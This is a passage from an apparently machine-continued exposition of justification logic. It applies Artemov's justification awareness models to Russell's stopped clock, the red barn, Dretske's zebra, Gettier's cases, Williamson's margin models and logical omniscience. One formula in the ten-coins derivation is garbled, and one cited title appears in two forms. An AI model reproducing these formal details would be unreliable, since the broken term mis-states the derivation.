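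The bad reason is also harder to find with a counterfactual test in this example than in Russell's. We can ask whether the man would still have thought of Balfour if the late Prime Minister's name had not begun with a B, but there is no similar question about the pupil because 16/64 could not have been anything but 1/4. In Ghari's semantics, w:B > B is true if B is true at every world, so the counterfactual version of factivity does not distinguish striking out the sixes from dividing by 16.

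Applying the method to other fractions does show that it is faulty. Striking out the threes in 13/34 also leaves 1/4, but 13/34 does not equal 1/4. As with the newspaper reports, factivity excludes w if w stands for the method in general, but not if it stands only for the pupil's one calculation.

### The red barn

The man in Russell's example has a bad reason for B and ignores a good one, but the man in the red barn example relies on both. He is driving through a district where, unknown to him, there are many papier-mâché barns, none of them red. He stops in front of a real red barn. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which credits the example to Goldman and Kripke, uses it to test whether knowledge is closed under logical consequence.

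Let B be "the object in front of me is a barn" and R be "the object in front of me is red". Seeing what looks like a barn does not seem to be enough for the driver to know B, because most of the barns he might have stopped at are fakes that look just like real ones. Seeing what looks like a red barn does seem to be enough for him to know B∧R, because no fake looks like a red barn. He would then know B∧R without knowing B, which obviously follows from it.

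The problem is hard even to state with a single modal operator, □. The driver believes B, B∧R and B∧R→B, so □ applies to all three. We can say that he knows B∧R but not B only by adding a comment outside the logic, and that comment appears to contradict the distribution axiom.

In a JAM, let u be the look of a barn, v the look of a red barn, and a the constant for the axiom B∧R→B. The model is sharp, with u* = {B} and v* = {B∧R}. Both B and R are true.

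1. a:(B∧R→B). From the constant specification.
2. v:(B∧R). From the choice of v*.
3. [a·v]:B. Application, from 1 and 2.

Let 𝒜 be the proper closure of {u, v} and ℰ the proper closure of {v}. The term a·v is in both sets, so the driver knows B, even though u is not in ℰ and so does not give him that knowledge. The mistake was to infer from one poor reason for B that he does not know B.

A colour-blind driver who stops in the same place accepts u but not v. For him, 𝒜∩ℰ contains only ground terms. He believes that there is a barn in front of him but, by the argument from Russell's example, does not know it.

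This treatment fits the way many epistemologists state closure. On the formulation preferred in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Closure Principles*, someone who knows one thing also knows a second if they correctly deduce it from the first and believe it through that deduction. This doesn't imply that the driver knows B if he believes it only because of u. A JAM counts more cases as knowledge because 𝒜 is closed under application, so anyone who accepts v also accepts a·v. A driver who notices the red barn but never draws the inference, and keeps relying on u, therefore still counts as knowing B.

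### Dretske's case against closure

Knowledge is closed under modus ponens in every JAM, so the red barn model shows how closure can fit the story but is not an argument for closure. Fred Dretske, who rejected closure, begins *The Case against Closure* (2014) by comparing knowledge with regret. Tom regrets drinking three martinis last night. He knows that this implies drinking something, but he does not regret drinking something. Since regret does not extend to all the known consequences of what one regrets, Dretske asks why knowledge should.

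His argument starts from the fact that a reason to believe a sentence is often no reason to believe its consequences. At a party you can see that there is wine left in a bottle. You know that if it is wine, it is not coloured water. But what you see is no reason to rule out coloured water, which would look the same. If you know that it is not coloured water, you know it because you tasted the wine earlier.

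Dretske grants that this example does not refute closure, because closure only requires you to have some reason or other for the consequence. His objection rests on cases where you have no other reason. Visitors to a zoo see a zebra in its pen. If it is a zebra, it is not a cleverly painted mule, but the visitors have done nothing to rule out a painted mule. According to closure, they do not know that the animal is a zebra unless they know that it is not a painted mule. We can invent a similar deception for anything we perceive, so Dretske concludes that closure leads to scepticism. He keeps closure for "lightweight" consequences, such as that the jar is not empty when you can see cookies in it, but gives it up for "heavyweight" ones, such as the existence of a world outside the mind.

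In a JAM, the zoo visitor can know more than Dretske would allow. Let Z be "the animal is a zebra" and M be "the animal is a painted mule". Let z be the animal's appearance, which justifies Z, and let b be a reason for Z→¬M. If she accepts both z and b, and both are in ℰ, then b·z is in 𝒜∩ℰ and she knows ¬M. Part of Dretske's point still holds, because z alone need not justify ¬M. But he would not agree that the visitor can rule out a painted mule by adding b to what she sees.

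Although b·z has the same form as a·v, Dretske's own account of knowledge allows a person to reject one without rejecting the other. *Epistemic Closure and Skepticism* (Barker and Adams 2010) states the account's main requirement, which is that a person knows P only if she believes P for reasons that she would not have if P were false. Dretske calls these conclusive reasons. The table applies the requirement to both examples.

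| Reason | Conclusion | If the conclusion were false | Conclusive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| u | There is a barn | The object would be a fake that looks like a barn | No |
| a·v | There is a barn | The object would be a fake, and so not red | Yes |
| z | The animal is a zebra | The pen would hold an animal that looks different | Yes |
| b·z | The animal is not a painted mule | The animal would be a painted mule that looks like a zebra | No |

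On this test the driver does know that there is a barn, and he knows it through a·v, as in the JAM. So Dretske can accept the reply to the red barn example. The real disagreement is over the zebra example, because there the premise passes the test and the conclusion fails it.

The disagreement comes from the difference between a counterfactual and a material conditional. In slides for a 2006 talk, Artemov translated Dretske's requirement as ¬F→¬t:F, which is logically equivalent to factivity, t:F→F. Factivity carries over from s and t to s·t in a sharp model, but Dretske's requirement does not, because the animal would look different if it were not a zebra but would look the same if it were a painted mule. The translation therefore removes the feature of Dretske's account that makes closure fail.

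Barker and Adams try to keep both the counterfactual requirement and closure. In their example, a boy named Jimmy recognizes a porpoise in the sea and infers that it is not a dolphinfish. He has never seen a dolphinfish and might mistake one for a porpoise. They argue that his reason for the conclusion is the known fact that the animal is a porpoise, rather than its look. The animal would not be a porpoise if it were a dolphinfish, so this fact is a conclusive reason. In the same way, the visitor's reason for ¬M would be the fact that the animal is a zebra. Jimmy's mother is an ichthyologist, and a dolphinfish would not look like a porpoise to her. Barker and Adams say she has "contrastive" knowledge, which Jimmy lacks, that the animal is a porpoise rather than a dolphinfish.

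The two kinds of knowledge correspond to different terms. If the look itself justifies "this is not a dolphinfish", the term is a variable. If the conclusion must be inferred from "this is a porpoise", the term is compound. A JAM can therefore represent Jimmy and his mother as having different reasons. But Barker and Adams derive closure from an account of what makes a reason good enough for knowledge, whereas closure is an assumption in a JAM, which requires ℰ to be closed under application. Someone who agrees with Dretske has no reason to accept that requirement.

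Justification logic also ties together closure and transmission, two principles that philosophers have tried to keep apart. Closure concerns which things a person knows if she knows others, while transmission concerns whether her reason for a premise gives her a reason for the conclusion. In *Closure and Transmission Again* (2022), Crispin Wright argues for a firm distinction between transmission, which is about acquiring warrant, and closure, which is about coordinating and revising the beliefs one already has. For example, a zoo visitor who is sure that an animal is a zebra but unsure that it isn't a painted mule has to change her mind about something, whether or not the animal's look can settle the doubt.

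In a JAM, closure holds only because reasons transmit. The proof that an agent who knows F→G and F also knows G works by constructing s·t, which is the transmitted reason. In the wine example, we can add a variable for the earlier taste and let it justify "this is not coloured water". But the model also contains the compound term that starts from the look of the bottle, and that term is in ℰ too. The guest then has two knowledge-producing reasons for this conclusion, while Dretske thinks she has only one.

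If b is in ℰ and the visitor accepts both b and z, there are therefore two ways to build a JAM for the zoo. We can leave z in ℰ, in which case she knows that the animal is not a painted mule, or we can remove z, in which case z no longer gives her knowledge that the animal is a zebra. To represent Dretske's own view, ℰ would have to contain b and z but not b·z.

In his reply to Dretske, John Hawthorne argues that if we give up closure, we also have to accept that someone can know a conjunction and be able to deduce one of its parts without being in a position to know that part. In the zebra case, Z∧¬M is false only when Z is false, because no zebra is a painted mule. The visitor's conclusive reason for Z is therefore also a conclusive reason for Z∧¬M, but it is not one for ¬M. So on Dretske's account, the visitor knows the conjunction without knowing one of its parts, which is what seemed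 to happen in the red barn story. Most philosophers find this harder to believe than that the visitor knows the animal is not a painted mule, but Dretske finds it easier to believe than scepticism.

### Gettier's disjunction

In the examples so far, the terms we had to keep out of ℰ were variables, but in Gettier's second case the faulty reason is compound. Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford. He has no idea where his friend Brown is, but he picks a city at random and validly infers "Jones owns a Ford, or Brown is in Barcelona". Jones does not own a Ford, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Smith's belief in the conclusion is therefore true and justified, but it is not knowledge.

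Let P be "Jones owns a Ford" and Q be "Brown is in Barcelona", where P is false and Q is true. Let the variable t be Smith's evidence, and let the constant c justify the axiom P→P∨Q. As before, each constant justifies at most one axiom and nothing else, and the model is sharp.

1. t:P. From the choice t* = {P}.
2. c:(P→P∨Q). From the constant specification.
3. [c·t]:(P∨Q). Application, from 1 and 2.

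Smith's accepted set, the proper closure of {t}, contains c·t, so he believes P∨Q. Since P is false, t is not factive and cannot be in ℰ. This does not imply that c·t is also outside ℰ, so it does not show that the definition of a JAM gives the right answer.

**Theorem.** In this model, the proper closure of {c·t} is a possible choice for ℰ. With that choice, Smith knows P∨Q.

**Proof.** The term c·t justifies only P∨Q, which is true, so c·t is factive. The constants are factive as well. Since the model is sharp, every term in the proper closure of {c·t} is factive, so this closure meets both conditions on ℰ. It does not contain t, because t is a variable and so is neither a constant, nor c·t, nor an application of one term to another. Finally, c·t is in 𝒜 and in ℰ and justifies P∨Q, so Smith knows P∨Q. ∎

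This is possible because a properly closed set can contain a compound term without its parts. The definition equally allows ℰ to contain only the ground terms, which avoids the wrong verdict because Smith then does not know P∨Q. Whoever builds the model has to choose, but here the reason to exclude c·t is plain from the term itself, since it contains t, and t supports a falsehood.

### Closing the set under subterms

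We can remove this freedom with one more condition. A subterm of a term is any term from which it is built, so the subterms of c·t are c, t and c·t itself. The condition is:

If s·t is in ℰ, then s and t are in ℰ.

Artemov's definition does not include it. Adding it gives ℰ a simple structure.

**Theorem.** If ℰ is properly closed and satisfies the new condition, then ℰ is the proper closure of the variables it contains.

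**Proof.** Let V be the set of variables in ℰ. Since ℰ is properly closed, it includes the proper closure of V. Conversely, take any term in ℰ. By the condition, all its subterms are in ℰ, so every variable in it belongs to V. The term is built from these variables and constants by application, so it is in the proper closure of V. ∎

To choose ℰ, we now only have to decide which variables produce knowledge. In a sharp model with factive constants, we can choose any set of factive variables, and the largest ℰ that satisfies the condition is the proper closure of the set of all factive variables.

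Under this condition, Smith does not know P∨Q in Gettier's case. Since t is not in ℰ, no term that contains t is in ℰ, so 𝒜∩ℰ contains only ground terms. None of these justifies P∨Q. If we make Q false as well as P, the terms justify the same formulas as before and the ground terms remain factive, but P∨Q is now false, so no ground term can justify it. If Smith later telephones Brown's hotel in Barcelona, he gains a reason y for Q. We can put y in ℰ, and he then knows P∨Q through a constant for Q→P∨Q applied to y, even if he still thinks that Jones owns a Ford.

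Gettier's first case, about the job and the ten coins, takes a longer term. Let H be "Jones will get the job", S "Smith will get the job", C "Jones has ten coins in his pocket" and D "Smith has ten coins in his pocket". The slides of Artemov's 2006 talk express "the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket" as (H→C)∧(S→D). Smith has evidence x for H and y for C. Artemov adds a reason z for H→¬S, the assumption that if Jones gets the job then Smith does not. Gettier does not mention it, but the argument fails without it. Writing p, d and e for ground terms that justify the logical principles involved, we get:

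1. [d·y]:(H→C). Since y justifies C, and d justifies C→(H→C).
2. [z·x]:¬S. Since z justifies H→¬S, and x justifies H.
3. [p·[z·x]]:(S→D). Since p justifies ¬S→(S→D).
4. ·[p·[z·x]]]:((H→C)∧(S→D)). Since e justifies the step from two sentences to their conjunction.

Smith's reason for "if I get the job, the man who gets it has ten coins" is his belief that he will not get the job. Both H and ¬S are false, but S→D is true because Smith happens to have ten coins. The term p·[z·x] is therefore factive, although two of its subterms are not. Without the new condition, ℰ could be the proper closure of {y, z, p·[z·x]}, and Smith would know the conclusion. The condition excludes p·[z·x] from ℰ because the term contains x.

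### False premises

The new condition resembles a common reply to Gettier, that knowledge must not rest on a false premise. The 2006 slides express that reply by requiring t:F→F for every assertion t:F on which the claim to knowledge relies. This requirement is slightly weaker than closing ℰ under subterms, because each subterm need only be factive, not knowledge-producing.

The difference matters in the red barn case. We treated v, the look of a red barn, as a single reason. Suppose instead that the driver infers B∧R from separate reasons, using u for B, y for R and a constant c for B→(R→B∧R). Then his reason for B∧R is [[c·u]·y], which contains u. Every subterm is factive, because there really is a red barn in front of him. So if we require only factive subterms, [[c·u]·y] can be in ℰ without u, and the driver can know B through a·[[c·u]·y] but not through u. He would have turned a poor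 reason for B into a good one by adding the colour and then removing it. This cannot happen if we close ℰ under subterms, because then [[c·u]·y] is in ℰ only if u is. With closure, the usual verdict on the red barn depends on the driver recognizing a red barn as such, rather than inferring it from a barn and a colour.

Artemov remarked in 2018 that false premises are neither necessary nor sufficient for a justification to fail. They are not necessary in his model of Russell's example, where the bad reason w is a variable that justifies one true sentence and so has no subterm that could be false. The condition excludes w only if we break w into parts. Let x be the man's reason to think that the late Prime Minister was Balfour, and let k be his reason for "if the late Prime Minister was Balfour, his name began with a B". If we replace w with k·x, then x is not factive and k·x cannot be in ℰ.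 We can analyse the cancelled sixes in the same way, where the false premise is the rule that striking out a shared digit never changes the value of a fraction.

This treatment is harder to apply to other cases. The 2006 slides describe one in which Smith looks into a room, sees a life-size replica of Jones in Jones's chair and concludes that Jones is in the room. Jones is in the room, but hiding under the desk. Smith does not seem to infer anything from a false sentence, and the evidence supports a true conclusion. We can insist that Smith tacitly relied on the false sentence "that figure is Jones" and give this step its own term. Otherwise the evidence is a factive variable, and the modeler has to leave it out of ℰ for some other reason, as with the look of a barn among fakes.

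Artemov argues that false premises are not sufficient either, because an atheist and a religious scientist can both produce reliable results, although one of them must have false beliefs. This is not a convincing objection to the subterm condition. The false belief matters only if it is a premise of the result. If the term for the result does not contain the reason for that belief, the condition allows the term in ℰ.

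A better objection uses a premise that is false but close to the truth. A traveller looks at her watch, reads 2:58 and infers that it is not yet four o'clock. The watch is one minute slow, so the premise "it is 2:58" is false, but she still seems to know the conclusion. Let x be the reading of the watch, with x* = {"it is 2:58"}. Then x is not factive, and once we close ℰ under subterms, no term containing x gives her knowledge.

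Some epistemologists accept such cases as knowledge that rests on a falsehood. Others reply that the traveller also relies, without noticing it, on a true premise, such as "it is about three o'clock". A JAM can represent this reply by giving that premise a separate variable, y, which is factive and can be in ℰ. She then knows the conclusion through y, and the false reading in x does not undermine her knowledge. But if y may stand for whatever approximate truth the watch supports, a defender of Smith could look for a similar truth behind the evidence about the Ford, perhaps "Jones has often driven a Ford". That defence fails because this sentence does not imply that Jones owns a Ford or that Brown is in Barcelona, whereas "it is about three o'clock" does imply that it is not yet four. The subterm condition can therefore separate the traveller from Smith, provided we first decide which true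 premises each relies on.

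## How the definitions differ from the modal treatment of knowledge

The traveller with the slow watch knows that it is not yet four because some accepted, knowledge-producing reason supports that conclusion. On the modal definition, she would know it because it is true at every world accessible to her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a difference between "there is" and "all". It compares the first to establishing a law of logic by producing a proof, and the second to showing that the law is true in all models.

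In a modal model, one accessible world where F is false is enough to show that someone does not know F, while showing that they know it requires checking every accessible world. In a JAM, one suitable term is enough to show knowledge, but we have to exclude every term to show that someone does not know F. The proof that Russell's man does not know B therefore had to cover infinitely many ground terms, which it did by making B false and leaving the terms as they were. This amounts to considering another possible world, and the same can be done in any JAM.

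**Theorem.** The agent in a JAM knows F exactly when F is true in every basic model of J⁻(CS) in which everything the agent knows is true.

**Proof.** If he knows F, then F is trivially true in all these models. Conversely, suppose F is true in all of them. By completeness, J⁻(CS) derives F from sentences he knows. The derivation uses only those sentences, theorems and modus ponens. He knows every theorem, and his knowledge is closed under modus ponens, so he knows F. ∎

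Russell's man knows only the theorems of J⁻(CS), so every basic model of J⁻(CS) counts as a world for him, including the one where B is false. That model replaces the Gladstone world, which we previously had to add by hand. But we still chose ℰ by hand, and a different choice could have excluded that model.

### What a modal description of Russell's case leaves out

Let KF mean "the agent knows F" and JF "the agent has a justified belief that F". Artemov writes the modal description of Russell's case as

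{B, JB, ¬KB}.

He objects that this description omits the right reason r. It is true of both the earlier model and a model that differs only in that r justifies nothing, but the man would come to know B by accepting r only in the earlier model.

A third operator can record the difference. In a JAM, define

- JF: some term in 𝒜 justifies F.
- EF: some term in ℰ justifies F.

EB is true in the first model and false in the second. KF is not equivalent to JF∧EF. KF implies both JF and EF, because a term in 𝒜∩ℰ is in each set, but the converse fails in Russell's case, where w makes JB true and r makes EB true, while no single term does both. The converse also fails for Ingrid, who ignored her excellent evidence and relied on the black cat.

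No cleverer definition will work either.

**Theorem.** Knowledge in a JAM is not definable from J and E.

**Proof.** Take the basic model for Russell's example, with ℰ the proper closure of {r}. Let one agent accept the proper closure of {w} and another the proper closure of {r}. If we replace w by r throughout a term, the new term justifies the same formulas, because w* = r* and the model is sharp. Both agents therefore believe exactly the same sentences. E is also the same for both, since ℰ has not changed. But the second agent knows B and the first does not. ∎

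A modal logician can still treat K as a third basic operator and describe the case as {B, JB, EB, ¬KB}. This partly answers Artemov's objection, because EB records that a good reason exists. However, the description does not imply that the man would know B if he came to rely on that reason.

### Gettier cases with two accessibility relations

Artemov grants that two operators are enough for the simpler examples. In the red barn case, K(B∧R) and K(B∧R→B) imply KB by distribution, so the driver knows that there is a barn. For the colour-blind driver, we can assume JB and ¬KB. These results match those of the JAM, although the modal version does not show which of the driver's two reasons gives him knowledge. For Gettier's disjunction, we let Jones own a Ford at every world that fits Smith's justified beliefs. We then add a world, accessible for knowledge, where Jones has no Ford and Brown is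 not in Barcelona.

In *A note on Gettier cases in epistemic logic* (2015), Timothy Williamson argues for Gettier's conclusion without relying on examples. Let R(w) be the set of worlds accessible from w for knowledge, and S(w) the set accessible for justified belief. Let a proposition be the set of worlds where it is true. Williamson proves that knowledge always implies justified belief exactly when S(w) ⊆ R(w) for every world w. The main step is that the agent at w knows the proposition R(w). If knowledge implies justified belief, the agent is also justified in believing R(w), so S(w) ⊆ R(w).

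Suppose every justified true belief were knowledge. The proposition S(w)∪{w} is true at w, and the agent is justified in believing it, so she would know it. R(w) would then contain no world outside S(w) except possibly w. Therefore, if an agent's knowledge leaves open two or more worlds that her justified beliefs exclude, she has a justified true belief that is not knowledge.

According to the PhilArchive abstract of Williamson's earlier paper *Gettier Cases in Epistemic Logic* (2013), Gettier cases arise because an agent's ignorance grows as the gap between appearance and reality widens. For example, in a model with only whole-degree temperatures, a thermometer reads 20 degrees. Whatever the real temperature is, the justified beliefs of the person reading it leave open 19, 20 and 21. If the thermometer is wrong by e degrees, her knowledge leaves open every temperature within e+1 degrees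 of 20.

| Real temperature | Open for justified belief | Open for knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19–21 | 19–21 |
| 21 | 19–21 | 18–22 |
| 23 | 19–21 | 16–24 |

At 23 degrees, she is justified in believing that it is at least 19 degrees. This belief is true, but it is not knowledge, because what she knows does not rule out 16, 17 or 18. At 21 degrees, everything she is justified in believing is true, yet she does not know that the temperature is between 19 and 21. In that case, like the driver among fake barns, she lacks knowledge even though she has not relied on anything false.

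In this model, a person can know something without knowing that she knows it. When the temperature is 23 degrees, she knows that it is at least 16. But for all she knows, it is 24, and if it were 24, she would not know that it is at least 16, because she could not rule out 15. So at 23 degrees she does not know that she knows this.

*Williamson on Gettier Cases in Epistemic Logic and the Knowledge Norm* (Cohen and Comesaña 2013) defends models in which traditional Gettier cases arise but fake-barn cases do not, and in which anyone who knows something knows that she knows it. The thermometer example has these features if knowledge leaves open only the temperatures within e degrees of 20, or within one degree if e is 0. At 23 degrees, 17 and 18 are still open, so the traditional Gettier case remains. At 21 degrees, only 19, 20 and 21 are open, so the fake-barn case disappears.

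The choice between the two rules need not be arbitrary. *Knowledge from Probability* (2021) derives the accessibility relations for knowledge and belief from the agent's evidence and from how normal each world is. It offers one definition for those who think, like Robert Stalnaker, that knowing something implies knowing that one knows it, and another for those who agree with Williamson that knowledge requires a margin for error.

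The modal approach explains more than a JAM does about which justifications produce knowledge. Let x be the thermometer reading, with x* = {"it is between 19 and 21 degrees"}. If the actual temperature is 23 degrees, x is not factive, so it cannot be in ℰ, the set of knowledge-producing justifications. If the temperature is 21 degrees, x is factive, but the definition of a JAM leaves open whether it produces knowledge. In the modal models, the answer follows from a general rule about error, although different models use different rules.

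According to Cohen and Comesaña (2013), in *Williamson on Gettier Cases and Epistemic Logic*, Williamson himself prefers a different notion of justification from the one in these models, one for which Gettier cases cannot arise. In a JAM, an agent who accepts only knowledge-producing reasons has no Gettier cases either, because he knows whatever he believes.

Williamson also extends his argument to justified beliefs that are not closed under inference from several premises. Someone may be justified in believing of each lottery ticket that it will lose, but not that they will all lose. No set of accessible worlds can represent this, since if each claim is true at all of them, so is their conjunction. Williamson therefore uses neighbourhood semantics, in which each world has a list of the propositions the agent is justified in believing there. A JAM cannot represent such an agent, because 𝒜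 is closed under application. If the agent accepts, for each ticket, a reason to think it will lose, and also accepts a reason to think that one will win, the agent believes ⊥.

Williamson knew of Artemov's earlier analysis of Gettier's cases. He chose plain epistemic logic because it assumes less and makes knowledge easier to compare with justified true belief, although he calls justification logic "an intriguing resource for epistemologists to exploit".

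He also warns against conjunctive definitions, because they do not let strength in one respect make up for weakness in another. Suppose we score evidence for reliability and detail, and scores of 9 and 3 or 3 and 9 are good enough, but 3 and 3 are not. No pair of separate minimum scores gives this result, because minimums low enough to admit the first two cases also admit the third.

Artemov's definition avoids the conjunction JF∧EF, but it still requires a single term to be both accepted and a member of ℰ. Strong acceptance therefore cannot make up for a poor reason, which seems right. Reliability can make up for lack of detail, because whoever chooses ℰ may weigh reliability and detail together when deciding which terms to include.

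### Replacing boxes with terms

The realization theorem connects modal logic and justification logic. The weakest standard modal logic, which shares the name K with the knowledge operator, has the distribution axiom and the rule of necessitation. Adding the truth axiom gives T, and adding □F→□□F to T gives S4. If we replace every term in a theorem of J with a box, we get a theorem of K. For example, x:A→[s+x]:A becomes □A→□A. Conversely, the realization theorem gives an algorithm that replaces each box in any theorem of K with a term to produce a theorem of J. The same holds for T and JT, and for S4 and LP, if the constants may justify any axiom.

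The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with the S4 theorem □A∨□B→□(□A∨B). The main steps in LP are:

1. a:(x:A→(x:A∨B)). From the constant specification.
2. x:A→!x:(x:A). Proof checking.
3. x:A→[a·!x]:(x:A∨B). From 1 and 2, by application.
4. b:(B→(x:A∨B)). From the constant specification.
5. y:B→[b·y]:(x:A∨B). From 4, by application.
6. x:A∨y:B→[a·!x+b·y]:(x:A∨B). From 3 and 5, by sum.

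The boxes in the antecedent become the variables x and y, which stand for arbitrary reasons. The outer box in the consequent becomes a term built from them. The modal theorem implies that if A is known or B is known, then □A∨B is known. The LP theorem also gives a way to construct the reason.

Artemov's base logic J⁻ has no such theorem for K, because it lacks sum. K proves □A∨□B→□(A∨B), so we would need a single term t such that

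x:A∨y:B→t:(A∨B).

J⁻(CS) does not prove this for any t when A and B are different sentence letters. Take a sharp model in which the constants justify only the axioms on the list, x justifies A, and the other variables justify nothing. Then t has to justify A∨B, so it cannot contain any variable except x. If instead y justifies only B and the other variables justify nothing, the same argument shows that t cannot contain x. So t is a ground term. But ground terms in such a model justify only theorems, and A∨B is not a theorem. A JAM does not need sum because the accepted term for A∨B may differ from case to case.

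The two approaches are not interchangeable, even where the realization theorem holds, because replacing terms with boxes loses information. In Russell's case, w:B and r:B both become □B. Realization restores terms only in theorems, which hold in every situation. The description {B, JB, ¬KB} is about one particular situation, so we cannot use realization to recover the missing reason r from it.

The explicit version of a theorem can also be more specific than the original. Let R be "it will rain". In T nobody can know R∧¬□R, "it will rain, but I do not know that it will". The encyclopedia's version in LP is

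¬x:(R∧¬[c·x]:R),

where c justifies (R∧¬[c·x]:R)→R. This excludes only a reason x for "it will rain, and c·x is not a reason to think so". It allows x to justify "it will rain, and y is not a reason to think so" for an unrelated reason y. The constant c also has to justify an axiom that mentions c itself, which Artemov's numbering of formulas for Russell's example rules out.

Some modal logics have no natural explicit version. One is the logic of formal provability, which contains Löb's principle, □(□F→F)→□F. If F is ⊥, the explicit version of this principle would be x:(s:⊥→⊥)→t:⊥ for some terms s and t. In a logic where all justifications are factive, s:⊥→⊥ is an axiom, so a constant can justify it. With that constant in place of x, we could derive that t justifies a contradiction.

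In *Justification Logic for Intuitionistic Modal Logic (Extended Technical Report)*, Marin and Padhiar (2025) prove realization for the intuitionistic modal logic IK and its extensions with intuitionistic versions of the principles that distinguish T and S4. These logics need separate terms for possibility, the satisfiers described earlier, and a new operation ▷ for the principle (◇A→□B)→□(A→B), where ◇ means "possibly". If μ:A implies t:B, for a satisfier μ and a proof term t, then μ▷t justifies A→B.

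The proof follows Artemov's original strategy of converting a modal proof into an explicit one step by step. Marin and Padhiar number the boxes and diamonds to keep track of them, and use a proof system whose sequents may contain other sequents. The system has no cut rule, which would let a proof use a formula that does not appear in its conclusion. The result is again about theorems, so it does not give a way to express which reasons an agent accepts.

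### Logical omniscience

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, what a person could know in principle is closed under consequence, but no plausible version of actual knowledge is. Justification logic seems to help distinguish the two because more distant consequences need longer justification terms.

Logical omniscience is less of a problem for t:F than for knowledge in a justification awareness model (JAM). The agent in a JAM knows every theorem of J⁻(CS) and every provable consequence of what he knows, so he is as omniscient as the agent in modal logic.

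*Knowing the Model* (Artemov 2016) gives the example of a mathematician who knows the axioms of arithmetic but does not know a theorem F, because nobody has found a proof yet. To represent her ignorance, a modal model needs an accessible world where the axioms are true and F is false, but no such world is consistent. Artemov takes this as an argument against the modal treatment. A JAM has the same difficulty, however, if its constants cover the logic used in the proof. The undiscovered proof then corresponds to a term built from the constants and her reasons for the axioms. If she accepts those reasons and they are knowledge-producing, closure under application puts that term in 𝒜∩ℰ, so in the model she already knows F.

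In 2014, Artemov and Roman Kuznets proposed a test for logical omniscience based on proof length. Roughly, a theory of knowledge avoids omniscience if, whenever it proves that F is known, F has a proof whose length is bounded by a polynomial in the length of that knowledge claim. The claim □F can be short even if every proof of F is very long, whereas t:F includes the term t, which grows with the argument it records.

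This reply defends claims of the form t:F. "The agent knows F" does not mention t, so in a JAM the claim leaves out the length of the term. To take length into account, we have to limit the terms. We can define an agent as knowing F within n steps if some term in 𝒜∩ℰ with at most n dots justifies F. If the agent knows F→G within m steps and F within n steps, then the agent knows G within m+n+1 steps, because s·t has all the dots of s and t and one more.

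For example, let y justify P₀, and let x₁, …, x₁₀₀ justify P₀→P₁, …, P₉₉→P₁₀₀. Suppose that all these reasons are accepted and knowledge-producing, that the model is sharp, and that there are no other reasons except constants for the axioms. A term for P₁₀₀ must contain all 101 variables, so it has at least 100 applications (dots). An agent limited to 50 steps knows P₅₀ but not P₅₁. The agent's knowledge is also hyperintensional, because 50 steps may be enough for A∧B but not for B∧A.

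The terms within the limit no longer form a properly closed set. The limit also measures an argument's length rather than how hard it is to find, and the mathematician may have missed a short proof. Because every axiom has a constant, she knows all axioms in zero steps, including ones too long for anyone to read.

### When a many-world JAM becomes a Kripke model

Artemov argues that the possible-worlds models of modal logic, also called Kripke models, are special cases of his own. In a many-world JAM, each world has its own basic model and its own sets 𝒜 and ℰ. World v is accessible from u (uRv) exactly when, for every term t and formula F, if t justifies F at u (t:F is true at u), then F is true at v.

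Two further assumptions turn this into a Kripke model:

- **Justification indifference:** at each world, all terms justify the same formulas.
- **The fully explanatory property:** if F is true at every world accessible from u, then some term justifies F at u.

The first assumption allows us to write □F for t:F, since it no longer matters which term we choose.

Under these assumptions, □F is true at a world u exactly when F is true at every world accessible from u. Every world is also accessible from itself.

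**Proof.** If □F is true at u, then F is true at every accessible world by the definition of R. Conversely, if F is true at all of them, the second assumption provides a term that justifies F at u, so □F is true there. For the last claim, recall that constants belong to ℰ and so are factive. By indifference, every other term justifies the same formulas as a constant, so it is factive too. Everything that any term justifies at u is therefore true at u, which is what uRu means. ∎

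The result is a model of the modal logic T, and Artemov notes that S5, the logic in which agents also know what they do not know, needs a further assumption about the decidability of justifications.

Indifference is a drastic assumption. If all terms justify the same formulas, it doesn't matter which ones the agent accepts, and he knows whatever he believes. In Russell's case, a constant would justify B because w does, so the man would know B. Requiring indifference only among accepted terms would have the same result, because the constants are in both 𝒜 and ℰ.

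This reduction yields models with one operator, but not models like Williamson's, which have separate relations for knowledge and justified belief. To get two relations, we can drop indifference and define K and J by quantifying over terms, as before. A world is accessible for knowledge if everything the agent knows is true there, and accessible for belief if everything he believes is true there. He believes whatever he knows, so every world accessible for belief is also accessible for knowledge, which is Williamson's condition S(w) ⊆ R(w). We then need a fully explanatory property for each relation.

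That property is the subject of *Knowing the Model*. There Artemov starts from worlds that already specify what the agent knows, and calls one world accessible from another if everything known at the second is true at the first. With a single sentence letter p, the logic S5 allows four worlds:

- A, where p is true and known.
- B, where p is true but not known.
- C, where p is false but not known to be false.
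- D, where p is false and known to be false.

These four worlds form fifteen non-empty sets, but only the seven that contain both B and C or neither are Kripke models. If a set contains B but not C, then p is true at every world accessible from B, so the modal definition would make the agent know p at B, contrary to the description of B.

Artemov's informal explanation is that agents in a Kripke model are assumed to know the model. If F is true at every accessible world and the agent knows which worlds those are, she can work out that F is true, and her knowledge of the model is her reason for F.

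In Artemov's example, Bob tosses a coin, and Ann knows that it will land heads or tails. The stakes are so high that she cannot afford to play without insurance, but this has never occurred to her, so she may have no reason to buy it. Let Q be the sentence that the stakes are that high. Q is true whichever way the coin lands, so if the model has only the heads world and the tails world, Ann knows Q under the modal definition. If we add worlds where Q is false, the model represents someone who wonders about the stakes and ought to buy insurance in case they are high.

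In a two-world JAM, Q can be true at both worlds while Ann has no accepted reason for it, so she does not know Q. As in the example of the buyer who never thought of a lawsuit, the model represents Ann's lack of a reason for Q but not her unawareness of it.

A many-world JAM can fail to be fully explanatory even if we include every world the definition allows. For example, suppose we add a second sentence letter P to Russell's model and let no variable justify anything that mentions P. Constants are factive at every world of a many-world JAM, so c:P→P is true at all of them. But c:P→P is not a theorem of J⁻(CS) and does not follow from B, so no term justifies it. The man does not know c:P→P, although it is true at every accessible world, because nothing in the definition of a JAM gives him a reason to think his constants are factive.

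## What makes a justification good enough for knowledge

No formula of a JAM expresses that a justification is good enough for knowledge, so we could not even give Russell's man a reason to think that his constants are. Egré and colleagues' logic of reason-based belief does have such formulas, where every reason is also a sentence about its own quality.

### Adequacy as a formula

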